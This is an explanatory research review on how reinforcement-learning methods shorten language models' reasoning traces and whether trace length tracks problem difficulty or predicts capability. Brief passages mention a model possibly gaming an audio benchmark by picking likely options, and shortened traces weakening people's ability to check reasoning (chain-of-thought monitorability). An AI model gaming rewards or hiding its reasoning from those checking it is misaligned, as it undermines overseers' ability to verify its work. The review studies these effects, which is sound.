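If an answer exceeds the cutoff $T$ by at least 32 tokens, everything after $T$ is trimmed and the checker scores the answer again. Suppose 31 right answers have 1,000 tokens each and one has 5,000. The mean is 1,125, the standard deviation is about 696 and the cutoff is about 3,213. Trimming removes the long answer's final answer, so its score drops from 1 to 0. Every advantage was zero before trimming, but now the long answer has an advantage of about −5.6 and each of the others about +0.18. Wu and colleagues trimmed fewer than 0.5% of answers, but each trimmed answer has a strong effect on the update.

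The same training without the trimming reached 51.5% on AIME 2024 with 6,879 tokens, so the rest of the training produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy and more than 80% of the fall in length. That training capped generation at about 8,000 tokens, which by itself discourages long answers.

The trimming then removed another quarter of the text on AIME 2024 with no loss of accuracy. On AMC, a set of easier competition problems, it removed about a third of the text, and accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. The two runs differed only in the trimming, so this is good evidence that the model did not need the text it dropped.

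Trimming was more harmful when Wu and colleagues also applied it to questions the model had not fully solved. Completions on AIME 2024 were about as long as before, at 5,071 tokens, but accuracy was 47.8% instead of 52.2%. The gap is only suggestive, since AIME 2024 has 30 problems and 4.4 percentage points is little more than one problem. A long answer to a question the model has not fully solved may contain a search that the model still needs.

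The trimming could also reduce exploration. Wu and colleagues found that trimming quickly made the model's use of words such as "wait" almost fully predictable, although these words often introduce a new line of reasoning. They added a penalty that slowed abrupt changes in how the model used such words. Without it, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 47.9% and completions were longer, at 6,057 tokens.

Completions also got shorter on programming problems, although all the training questions were mathematical. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, completion length fell from 13,706 tokens to 6,903 and accuracy rose from 16.4% to 22.6%.

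### Steps that nothing later depends on

Average completion length doesn't show which parts of a trace were removed. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) maps how the steps of a trace depend on each other, and uses the map both to train a model, with a method called RECAP, and to check what the training removed.

They made the map by splitting a trace into steps and having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, label the links between them. A support link means a later step needs an earlier one. A context link means the earlier step is helpful but not necessary, and a restatement link means the later step only repeats it. The labelling model did not see the correct answer.

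A step is a dead end if no chain of links leads from it to the final answer. Suppose a trace for the counting question has these steps:

1. There are 33 multiples of 3.
2. There are 20 multiples of 5.
3. There are 50 even numbers.
4. There are 6 multiples of both 3 and 5.
5. 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.
6. The answer is 47.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 support step 5, which supports step 6. No other step uses step 3, so it is a dead end. The dead-end share is one in six, or about 17%.

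RECAP turns the map into credit by working backwards from the final answer, which starts with a credit of 1. Each step passes its credit back to the steps it depends on:

$$c_i=\sum_{j}\frac{\gamma_{ij}}{W_j}\,c_j$$

Here $c_i$ is the credit of step $i$, and the sum covers the later steps $j$ that link back to it. The weight $\gamma_{ij}$ is highest for support links, lower for context links and zero for restatements. $W_j$ is the total weight of all the links into step $j$, so no step can pass on more credit than it has. In the example, step 5 receives a credit of 1 from step 6 and passes a third of it to each of steps 1, 2 and 4, while the count of even numbers receives none.

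A mistaken step can also have high credit if the rest of the trace builds on it. RECAP therefore measures how much each step raises or lowers the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and combines this with the credit into a score. If $w_i$ is the step's score divided by the average score in the trace, the advantage of each token in the step is

$$A_i=(0.7+0.3\,w_i)\,A$$

where $A$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole answer. A useless step in a right answer still gets 70% of the normal credit, so the method only tilts training towards the useful steps.

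Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way. Its completions on four mathematics benchmarks were 8% to 31% shorter than with ordinary GRPO, and its pass@1 was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points higher. They then had three models label the traces, and the ranges below show how much the models' labels differed.

| Training | Steps per answer | Dead-end steps | Tokens in dead-end steps |
|---|---|---|---|
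| None | 12.69 | 23.7–29.1% | 21.6–25.8% |
| GRPO | 9.25 | 19.5–25.3% | 11.1–17.2% |
| GRPO with a simple length penalty | 7.49 | 9.6–13.6% | 6.4–10.4% |
| RECAP | 4.29 | 5.4–5.7% | 3.3–4.0% |

The simple length penalty also removed many dead ends, but it seems to have removed something useful, because accuracy was about two percentage points lower than with ordinary GRPO on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

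The dead-end shares may exaggerate RECAP's effect. Its answers had fewer than half as many steps as GRPO's but at most 31% fewer tokens, so its steps must have been longer on average. A longer step is more likely to contain something that later text uses, and a step like that doesn't count as a dead end even if part of it is useless.

Counting equations avoids this problem. During RECAP training, total tokens fell by 23.7% and equations by 24.5%, while tokens per equation in correct answers barely changed, from 36.4 to 36.8. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they marked the individual operations in some traces by hand. The model was therefore writing out fewer operations, rather than describing the same ones in fewer words. RECAP doesn't penalize length directly, so a length penalty might affect the wording differently.

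Counting equations can't show whether the missing ones were unnecessary, because a model that does a calculation internally also writes fewer equations. Zhou and colleagues provide stronger evidence by shuffling the credits among the steps of each trace. Completions then averaged 340 tokens, close to RECAP's 352, but accuracy was 79.1% instead of 81.9%. A model can therefore write similarly short completions and do worse if its training favours the wrong steps.

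### Penalties that protect right answers and useful steps

Many length penalties subtract an amount from the reward, so a model can raise its reward by giving short answers even when they are wrong. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, avoid this by multiplying instead. Their method, GR3, changes the reward $R$ of an answer with $\ell$ tokens to

$$\hat{R}=\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

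where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same question. They set $\alpha$ to 0.33. A right answer of average length then scores about 0.75, one half as long scores 0.86 and one twice as long scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores zero whatever its length. Because the method compares each answer with others to the same question, it also allows longer answers to harder questions.

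They trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model with GRPO and with GR3. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4%, 13,213 | 39.4%, 14,032 | 92.1%, 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1%, 11,079 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 92.1%, 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1%, 7,923 | 46.9%, 8,582 | 94.0%, 1,764 |

The GR3 model was more accurate than the GRPO model on all three benchmarks, and its completions were far shorter, so most of the GRPO model's extra text was probably unnecessary. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that GR3 does better because a shorter answer spreads the reward over fewer unimportant tokens, which makes the important steps easier to learn. This explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

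GR3 also worked when a reward model scored the answers to open-ended requests. GRPO lengthened Qwen3-8B's replies on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. Training with GR3 instead raised the score to 92.8 with replies of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require longer replies.

A length penalty can also vary across the steps of an answer. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) divided traces into steps of about 350 tokens and measured how much each step raised the model's probability of the correct answer. Most steps added little or nothing, and only 4% had a gain above 0.5. Longer traces had a smaller share of steps with large gains.

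Their method, SWAP, penalizes an answer if it is longer than the median right answer to the same question. With a median of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 1,500 is 50% too long and gets a total penalty of 0.5. The method divides this penalty among the steps in proportion to

$$e^{-g_k/\tau}$$

where $g_k$ is the gain from step $k$ and $\tau$ controls how strongly the gains matter. If $\tau$ is 1 and three steps have gains of 2, 0 and 0, their penalties are about 0.03, 0.23 and 0.23. SWAP also rewards steps directly for their gains, though only in right answers.

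The table shows the results for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. The last column is an average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4%, 4,777 | 26.7%, 12,571 | 47.7%, 9,775 |
| Penalty on the whole answer | 79.5%, 1,534 | 29.8%, 6,287 | 48.6%, 4,251 |
| Step rewards, penalty spread evenly | 86.4%, 2,064 | 32.9%, 6,568 | 53.4%, 4,676 |
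| SWAP | 86.5%, 1,597 | 33.9%, 4,915 | 53.4%, 3,486 |

On MATH-500, the whole-answer penalty and SWAP produced completions of almost the same length, but SWAP's accuracy was seven percentage points higher. The whole-answer penalty had evidently removed useful reasoning. SWAP's higher accuracy seems to come mainly from the rewards for useful steps, since the version that spread the penalty evenly was just as accurate. Directing the penalty at the least useful steps shortened completions by another quarter.

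Zhou and colleagues point out that measuring each step's immediate gain can undervalue steps that are useful only because of what the model does with them later. In the counting question, finding the 6 multiples of both 3 and 5 might not make 47 more probable until the model subtracts them. SWAP could penalize such a step too heavily. When Li, Li and colleagues gave the step scores too much weight, accuracy on the AIME problems fell sharply.

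### Losses that one benchmark can hide

Wu and colleagues repeated their training with a stricter generation cap of about 4,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect depended on the difficulty of the problems:

| Benchmark | Before training | 4,000-token cap | 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.3%, 3,557 | 94.5%, 861 | 95.0%, 1,369 |
| AMC | 88.9%, 6,578 | 87.4%, 1,472 | 90.6%, 2,786 |
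| AIME 2024 | 72.4%, 10,299 | 65.3%, 2,622 | 73.2%, 4,151 |
| AIME 2025 | 56.0%, 12,385 | 52.5%, 2,782 | 59.6%, 5,301 |

On MATH-500, the model trained under the stricter cap wrote about three quarters less and was just as accurate, but on AIME 2024 its accuracy fell by seven percentage points. Testing only on MATH-500 would therefore have made the missing text seem redundant. All the tests allowed more than 32,000 tokens, so the model had room to write longer answers, but training had taught it to write short ones.

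Comparing a model only with its own starting point can also hide a loss. On AIME 2024, the stricter cap raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.0% to 43.1%, but the looser cap raised it to 52.2%. For all three model sizes, accuracy was 8 to 9 percentage points lower with the stricter cap than with the looser one.

Performance doesn't always decline first on hard problems. Li, Lou and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with several methods and compared the results after 800 steps. One method penalized correct answers that were long compared with other answers to the same question.

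| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| 4,000-token limit | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
| Penalty on long right answers | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0%, 8,760 | 88.7%, 2,405 |

With the penalty on long correct answers, accuracy held up on AIME 2024 but collapsed on the easier MATH-500. Li, Lou and colleagues say the penalty favours shallow reasoning on easier problems. A likely reason is that most sampled answers to an easy question are correct, so their rewards differ mainly in the length penalty. GRPO then divides these differences by the rewards' standard deviation, which can turn even a tiny penalty into a strong push towards shorter answers.

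The MATH-500 column also shows that length alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Completions averaged 1,438 tokens with the 4,000-token limit and 1,265 with the penalty on long right answers, but the two models' accuracies differed by 26 percentage points.

Useful reasoning can disappear even without a length penalty. Zhou and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model with ordinary GRPO. On MATH-500, its completions shortened from 2,488 tokens to 1,347, and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.3%. With RECAP, the same model's completions were slightly longer, at 1,513 tokens, and its accuracy was 87.4%. Accuracy under GRPO also fell on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but those drops are less certain because accuracy varied widely between repeated tests.

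### Answers that never finished

The average length can also fall because fewer answers run on until they hit the generation cap. This happened in *CodeReasoner* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict a short Python program's output from its input, or to find an input that would produce a given output.

The model was first trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. This taught it to follow a program's execution, but also made it prone to repeating itself. On one question, it switched endlessly between treating the input as a string and as a list. On a benchmark where the model must give an input, accuracy fell from 66.0% before this training to 45.6% after it.

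They then trained the model with GRPO and a generation cap of 4,096 tokens. The share of answers that hit the cap fell from about 35% to 5%, and the average length fell too. Accuracy on the questions that ask for an input rose to 86.3%.

Average length can fall a lot just because fewer answers are left unfinished, even if finished answers get no shorter. Suppose 35% of answers are cut off at 4,096 tokens and the rest average 1,000. The overall average is then about 2,080 tokens. If the unfinished share falls to 5% and the finished answers still average 1,000, the overall average falls to about 1,150.

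Finishing more answers can't explain all of the improvement in accuracy. A right answer earned a reward of 2 and any other answer earned 0, so the rise in average reward from 0.6 to 1.8 means the share of right answers during training rose from 30% to 90%. The share of unfinished answers fell by only 30 percentage points, so even if all of those answers had become right, they would account for only half of the gain.

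Although the model had been writing too much, the reasoning that remained was important. When Tang, Ye and colleagues made the model answer without writing any reasoning, its average accuracy over eight tasks fell from 77.1% to 48.9%, below the 59.0% that the original model averaged before any of this training.

### Steps that the model no longer writes

Written reasoning can disappear almost completely while accuracy improves. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, the study in which a model's answers shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO, reports higher accuracy after this training on all three of its benchmarks, which test the understanding of speech, music and other sounds:

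| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| GRPO with rewards for reasoning and a length penalty | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

The accuracy gain under GRPO has at least two possible explanations. The model may have become better at recognizing sounds and working out the answer internally, or it may have learned to pick options that tend to be right instead of listening carefully. Its reasoning traces are nearly empty, so a reader can't use them to tell which explanation is correct.

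The version that kept its written reasoning was 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the GRPO version. This suggests the reasoning helped, but the extra rewards also taught the model to base its answers on details in the recording, which could have improved accuracy separately. A stronger length penalty lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on each benchmark.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Models with better pretraining may therefore omit more steps from a trace and still perform them.

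Unwritten steps matter to someone who has to check the answer, though they may not matter to someone who only needs to know it. Li, Lou and colleagues warn that methods such as theirs could shorten traces too much in safety-critical uses, where people need the full reasoning to verify a result.

### Teaching a model with shortened traces

Developers can also shorten reasoning by editing existing traces and training a model to imitate the edited versions. Ring-Zero's developers did this by having the model remove the redundant parts of its own correct answers. *Compress-Distill* (2026) describes three mistakes a model can make when it shortens traces: merging two steps that should stay separate, inventing a number, or leaving out one of the cases in an argument.

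This damage can go unnoticed because the final answer is still correct. *Compress-Distill* describes a procedure in which a program checks the answer before the trace is shortened, then reattaches the answer unchanged. A shortened trace for the counting question could read "33 + 20, so 47", with the subtraction missing. It would still pass as a good example because its answer is right, and a student model would learn to skip steps in the same way.

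Comparing student models trained on full traces with those trained on shortened ones gives only a rough idea of how much harm comes from losing important steps. A student trained on shortened traces may do worse because an important step is missing, or because the compressed style is hard to imitate. *Compress-Distill* therefore treats the difference in accuracy as an upper limit on that harm and checks the traces separately.

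Training on shortened traces doesn't always produce a concise model. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that student models became concise when they learned from traces that were short to begin with. Students trained on compressed versions of long traces still wrote at length, so their outputs shrank much less than their training examples had.

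## Does length track problem difficulty or the computation a model performs?

Models tend to write longer reasoning traces for harder problems, judged by how long people take to solve them. But the match is loose, and it can break down on problems that are unfamiliar or that the model can't solve. A model may also write much of a trace after it could already have given the right answer.

Whether length tracks difficulty affects what a shorter completion means. Suppose a model's average completion falls from 6,000 tokens to 3,000 on the same questions, with no loss of accuracy. If the model writes only as much as a problem requires, it probably now solves these questions with about half the reasoning. If length is mostly a habit, the model may be doing the same reasoning with less unnecessary text. Habit clearly plays some part, since answers can grow during training even on questions the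 model already solved every time.

Length always measures computation in one sense, because the model runs its whole network once for every token. But it does this whether the token repeats the question or completes a proof, and the deep-thinking ratio is meant to distinguish between such tokens.

### Mazes with a known amount of work

For most questions, nobody knows exactly how much work a solution needs. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, got around this by using mazes, where a standard algorithm called A* provides a count. Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls, and the task is to get from a start cell to a goal cell. A* repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

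$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to the cell and $h(n)$ is the distance from there to the goal if there were no walls. A cell that is 5 moves from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, has a value of 5 + 7 = 12. Walls can force the algorithm to explore many cells that lead nowhere. Palod and colleagues defined a maze's difficulty as the number of operations A* needs, counting each time it lists a new cell or explores one.

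They generated 500,000 mazes with Wilson's algorithm and recorded every A* operation as text, followed by the path. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch to write this text. The model found a correct path in 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind.

On mazes like those in its training data, the model wrote visibly longer traces when A* needed more operations. This correlation disappeared on mazes generated by a different method. The model did worst on 100 grids with no walls, which should be the easiest. It found a valid path in only 5, and on some it kept writing until it hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens.

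Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation the problem needs. They also warn against treating long traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1 as a sign of effort.

The experiments by Palod and colleagues show that a model can write traces whose length matches difficulty on familiar problems but not on others. They do not establish the broader conclusion that distance from the training data determines length. Comparing types of maze shows only that the link between length and difficulty is weaker on unfamiliar ones. To support the broader conclusion, the researchers would have to measure distance from the training data and find that length changes with it.

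The test for a link between trace length and difficulty is also too strict in places. On the empty grids, it required traces about as long as the A* trace. A model that always wrote twice as much as A* would fail, even though its trace length would follow difficulty perfectly. The model also failed on 95 of the 100 empty grids, so the lengths there mostly come from failed attempts.

Small models trained on mazes are also a weak guide to large models trained by reinforcement learning. The maze model only imitated A* traces, and no reward favoured the traces that led to a correct path. There is some evidence that the training method matters. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that the correlation between trace length and human response time averaged 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for models trained to imitate a reasoning model's output, though the difference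 is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). If the difference holds up, the maze result may apply best to imitation-trained models, which were also the starting point for many experiments on shortening completions.

### Length and human response times

Human response times can measure how difficult a question is when nobody can count the operations needed to answer it. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes the best-known comparison, in which de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same set of problems, which covered seven types. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens. Puzzles about how one coloured grid turns into another took the most of both.

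*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the averages for the seven problem types was 0.97. Among problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57. The lower figure is more useful for judging individual problems, because the higher one is based only on averages for seven types.

Longer questions take longer to read, which could explain part of the match between human response times and trace lengths. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed this effect statistically. He gave 120 people and eight models short stories with the middle missing and asked which of two explanations fitted better. For the seven reasoning models, the correlations between trace length and human response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, so trace length accounted for 5% to 30% of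 the remaining variation in response times. When Arthur averaged 25 traces per question, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.41 to 0.55, although he also changed the sampling temperature. A single trace is probably a noisy measure of how hard a question is for a model.

DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, had a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. This difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from reinforcement learning.

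In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) studied decisions with no correct answer. He showed each of 1,854 people 15 pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson controlled the difficulty by choosing which slurs the posts contained. The choice is easy when only one post contains a serious slur, but harder when both contain the same one, because people have to consider other details.

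People took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. The correlation between response time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs.

When Davidson averaged over random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed at about 0.14 to 0.19, so the increase reflects real differences between kinds of decision, not averaging alone. Trace length could help a moderation team identify the kinds of cases that people find hard, but it would be a poor guide to how hard a single case is.

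One objection to all these studies is that a trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Davidson replies, citing de Varda and colleagues, that a trace need not be faithful for its length to track difficulty. This is correct, because if a model reliably writes more on hard questions, the length of its trace carries information about difficulty even if the explanation in it is invented. But the reply doesn't establish whether a shorter trace contains more efficient reasoning, which depends on the text's role in producing the answer.

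Hu and Wang compared how much two GPT-OSS models wrote for easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as sums with and without carrying, at three effort settings. The harder version got more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. These were not 48 independent tests, because the effort setting barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces, and some of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Still, if the models had simply learned to be wordy, the pattern would not be so consistent.

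A long trace can mean that the problem is hard, that the attempt is going badly, or both. In Wang's analysis of visual puzzles, five models produced longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, while people showed the opposite pattern.

If one model writes half as much as another, it may be doing the same work in fewer words. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) separated the work in a trace from the wordiness of the writing. Across 25 models, wordiness varied about ninefold and was only weakly related to model size.

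### Puzzles where length fell as difficulty rose

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that completion length can fall when problems become too hard. They tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.

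The models at first wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew. The traces began to shorten near the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed to almost zero, even though most were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a basic limit on how models scale their reasoning.

Much of the criticism concerned the puzzles. In *River Crossing*, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that versions with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution. He also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out. Shojaee and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper that they mainly compare different sizes of the same puzzle, and that difficulty for a model also depends on what it saw in training.

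Lawsen also suggested that models cut long answers short instead of failing to reason, and he cited an output in which a model wrote that it was doing this. The limit of 64,000 tokens can't explain failures with eight disks, because the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens at his estimate of 10 tokens per move. When he asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. But this program is well known, and writing it is a different task from listing 32,767 moves without a mistake.

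*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four. It used the most tokens and failed most often with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. In this puzzle, length tracked how tightly the rules restricted the solution rather than the size of the puzzle.

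Failed attempts at a puzzle can be short or long. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model struggled with about eight or more disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. Its total tokens fell on the larger puzzles, partly because an early mistake ended the attempt. But when two copies of the model worked together, they kept writing long exchanges on puzzles they couldn't solve, often moving back and forth between the same positions.

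All these models date from the first half of 2025, so the problem sizes at which they failed don't show what current models can do. The results are still a reason to interpret length cautiously, because a model may write less when a problem is easy or when it stops without solving it.

### The shortest part of a trace that is enough

Trace length is a circular measure of difficulty if the aim is to find out whether length follows difficulty. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, instead define a question's difficulty for a model as the shortest opening of its trace that is enough to produce the right answer. They split a trace into steps at the line breaks and cut it off after each one. They then add a phrase that makes the model answer immediately. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer after $i$ steps and $y$ is the right answer, the difficulty is

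$$\tau=\min\{\,i:\hat{y}_i=y\,\}$$

The table shows an invented trace for the earlier question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 47.

| Steps kept | Last step kept | Answer if stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50 |
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3. | 33 |
| 2 | There are 20 multiples of 5. | 53 |
| 3 | 6 numbers are multiples of both. | **47** |
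| 4 | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | **47** |
| 5 | But "or" might exclude numbers divisible by both. | 41 |
| 6 | So the answer is 41. | 41 |

The difficulty is 3, although the trace has 6 steps, and it would still be 3 if the model had continued for another hundred. Caldarella and colleagues call this case harmful overthinking because the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. If the model had kept 47 to the end, the extra steps would be verbose overthinking, which adds unnecessary text but leaves the answer correct.

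They tested five models on questions with images and two on text alone. On the image benchmarks, the models often needed few or no written steps, but wrote many. The results for text were similar:

| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8%, 126 steps | 77.9%, 29 steps |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3%, 373 steps | 91.7%, 30 steps |
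| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4%, 177 steps | 84.7%, 31 steps |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9%, 514 steps | 72.2%, 145 steps |

A real system couldn't reach the scores in the last column, because finding the stopping point requires knowing the right answer. The measure also gives the model many chances to be right by luck. On a question with four options, ten independent guesses would include the right one about 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues point out that models lost right answers more often on questions without options (24% against 11%), where lucky guesses are rarer, so pure guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But a model may consider several answers before it has a good reason to prefer one, and the measure counts the right one as soon as it appears.

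Text after the first right answer can still be useful. Caldarella and colleagues stopped each trace once its answer had stayed the same for two steps, a rule that doesn't require knowing the right answer. This shortened the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. The share of questions on which the model reached a right answer but ended on a wrong one rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Evidently, some of the steps cut had helped the model recover from a mistake.

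A model may also reach an answer internally before its trace states one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the timing of the internal and written answers step by step and found that they agreed on only about 62% of steps. Agreement varied greatly between tasks, reaching 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems with a clear step-by-step structure. Where agreement is low, the number of steps before the written answer is a poor measure of how long the model took to reach it.

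### When written steps help at all

Writing out a trace can lower accuracy even when the trace is as long as the work requires. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models to decide whether statements in formal logic are true. Some learned to write a proof before the verdict, while others learned to give only the verdict. The training statements had proofs up to the median length for their type, and the test statements needed longer ones.

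Tong and colleagues describe each type of statement by its depth, the number of steps needed to settle a statement, and its breadth, the number of different statements of a given size. Written proofs usually helped models on broad, shallow types, but models that answered directly did better on narrow, deep ones. The gap reached 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on statements about fitting pigeons into too few holes, whose proofs can be extremely long.

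The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a short account of the study, explains that long traces dilute the information a model needs to reach the right answer. Many traces on deep problems also never finished. When the models did give an answer, those that wrote proofs generally made fewer mistakes.

The direct models' success doesn't show that they did the same reasoning internally. The verdict is only true or false, so a model may get it right from a pattern in the statement, without anything like a proof. The models that wrote proofs had also learned by imitating a search program, including its wrong turns. Tong and colleagues caution that these results don't give a complete picture of models trained by reinforcement learning, which develop their own traces and could learn to skip steps that a search program has to write.

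## Can the length curve early in training predict later capability?

Nobody appears to have shown that the length curve early in training can predict later capability. A good early indicator would have to predict final scores better than early accuracy alone, across many training runs, and no published study seems to have tested completion length this way. In individual runs, some models wrote more as they improved, some wrote more without improving, and others wrote less and less until their accuracy collapsed.

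If developers could reliably tell at step 200 how a run would turn out at step 2,000, they could save a lot of money by stopping weak runs and using the computing time for better ones.

### What an early indicator has to do

Suppose a developer has records of 50 finished runs. For run $i$, let $a_i$ be the accuracy at step 200 on questions kept out of training, $\Delta\ell_i$ the change in average completion length up to that step, and $F_i$ the final score. The developer can compare two forecasts:

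$$F_i\approx\beta_0+\beta_1a_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_i\approx\beta_0+\beta_1a_i+\beta_2\,\Delta\ell_i$$

The developer fits both formulas to 40 of the runs and uses them to predict the other 10. Length is a useful early indicator only if the second formula's errors on those 10 runs are clearly smaller than the first's. A correlation between early length and the final score wouldn't be enough, because length often rises with accuracy, which the developer already measures.

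The runs used to estimate $\beta_2$ must also differ in the ways that future runs will. The loss function, the generation cap and the mix of questions can all change completion length. Doubling Ring-Zero's cap, for example, nearly doubled the length of its completions but barely raised its reward. A value of $\beta_2$ learned from one training recipe could therefore be wrong for another.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared two runs that started from the same model and used the same algorithm to train on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one run, completions got slightly shorter while validation accuracy improved a lot. In the other, completions kept growing and accuracy didn't improve. Xie and colleagues conclude that length alone is not a valid measure of performance during training.

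Two runs are enough to show that length can mislead, but not how often. These two also differed in their settings and puzzle difficulty, and Xie and colleagues presented them as a positive and a negative example. Their main run looks more like DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its completions grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first 1,000 steps, and full training raised accuracy on the puzzles from 19% to 89%.

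They also trained a base model and an instruction-tuned model in the same way. The instruction-tuned model was consistently slightly more accurate, even though the base model's completions grew faster.

### Forecasts from reward and entropy

Researchers have done more work on forecasting training from the reward than from completion length. *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training* (Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta, 2026) reports training runs for four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In each run the reward rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. About 70% to 80% of the total gain came before the plateau, which began roughly a fifth of the way through training.

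They propose stopping when recent progress is small compared with all the progress so far:

$$\frac{\bar r_t-\bar r_{t-k}}{\bar r_t-\bar r_1}\le\delta$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average reward at step $t$, $k$ is the number of steps to look back, and $\delta$ is a threshold. If the reward has risen from 0.20 to 0.60 but was already 0.59 $k$ steps ago, the ratio is 0.01/0.40, or 2.5%. With $\delta = 5\%$, training would stop.

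Ghosh and colleagues also suggest a general formula for the reward of a model of size $M$ after $t$ steps:

$$R(t,M)=R_{\text{steady}}\left(1-e^{-t/M^{0.3}}\right)$$

This curve is steepest at the very start, so it can't reproduce the slow first phase they observed. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) uses a curve with a kind of inertia, which allows a slow start. This second curve fitted the average path of stable runs well, but it fitted evaluation results much less well when GRPO sampled only 4 answers per question.

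Neither approach uses completion length, and both have limits as forecasts of capability. Fitting a curve to a finished run is easier than predicting an unfinished one, and the training reward can be a poor guide to accuracy on new questions, as the *DAPO* runs showed.

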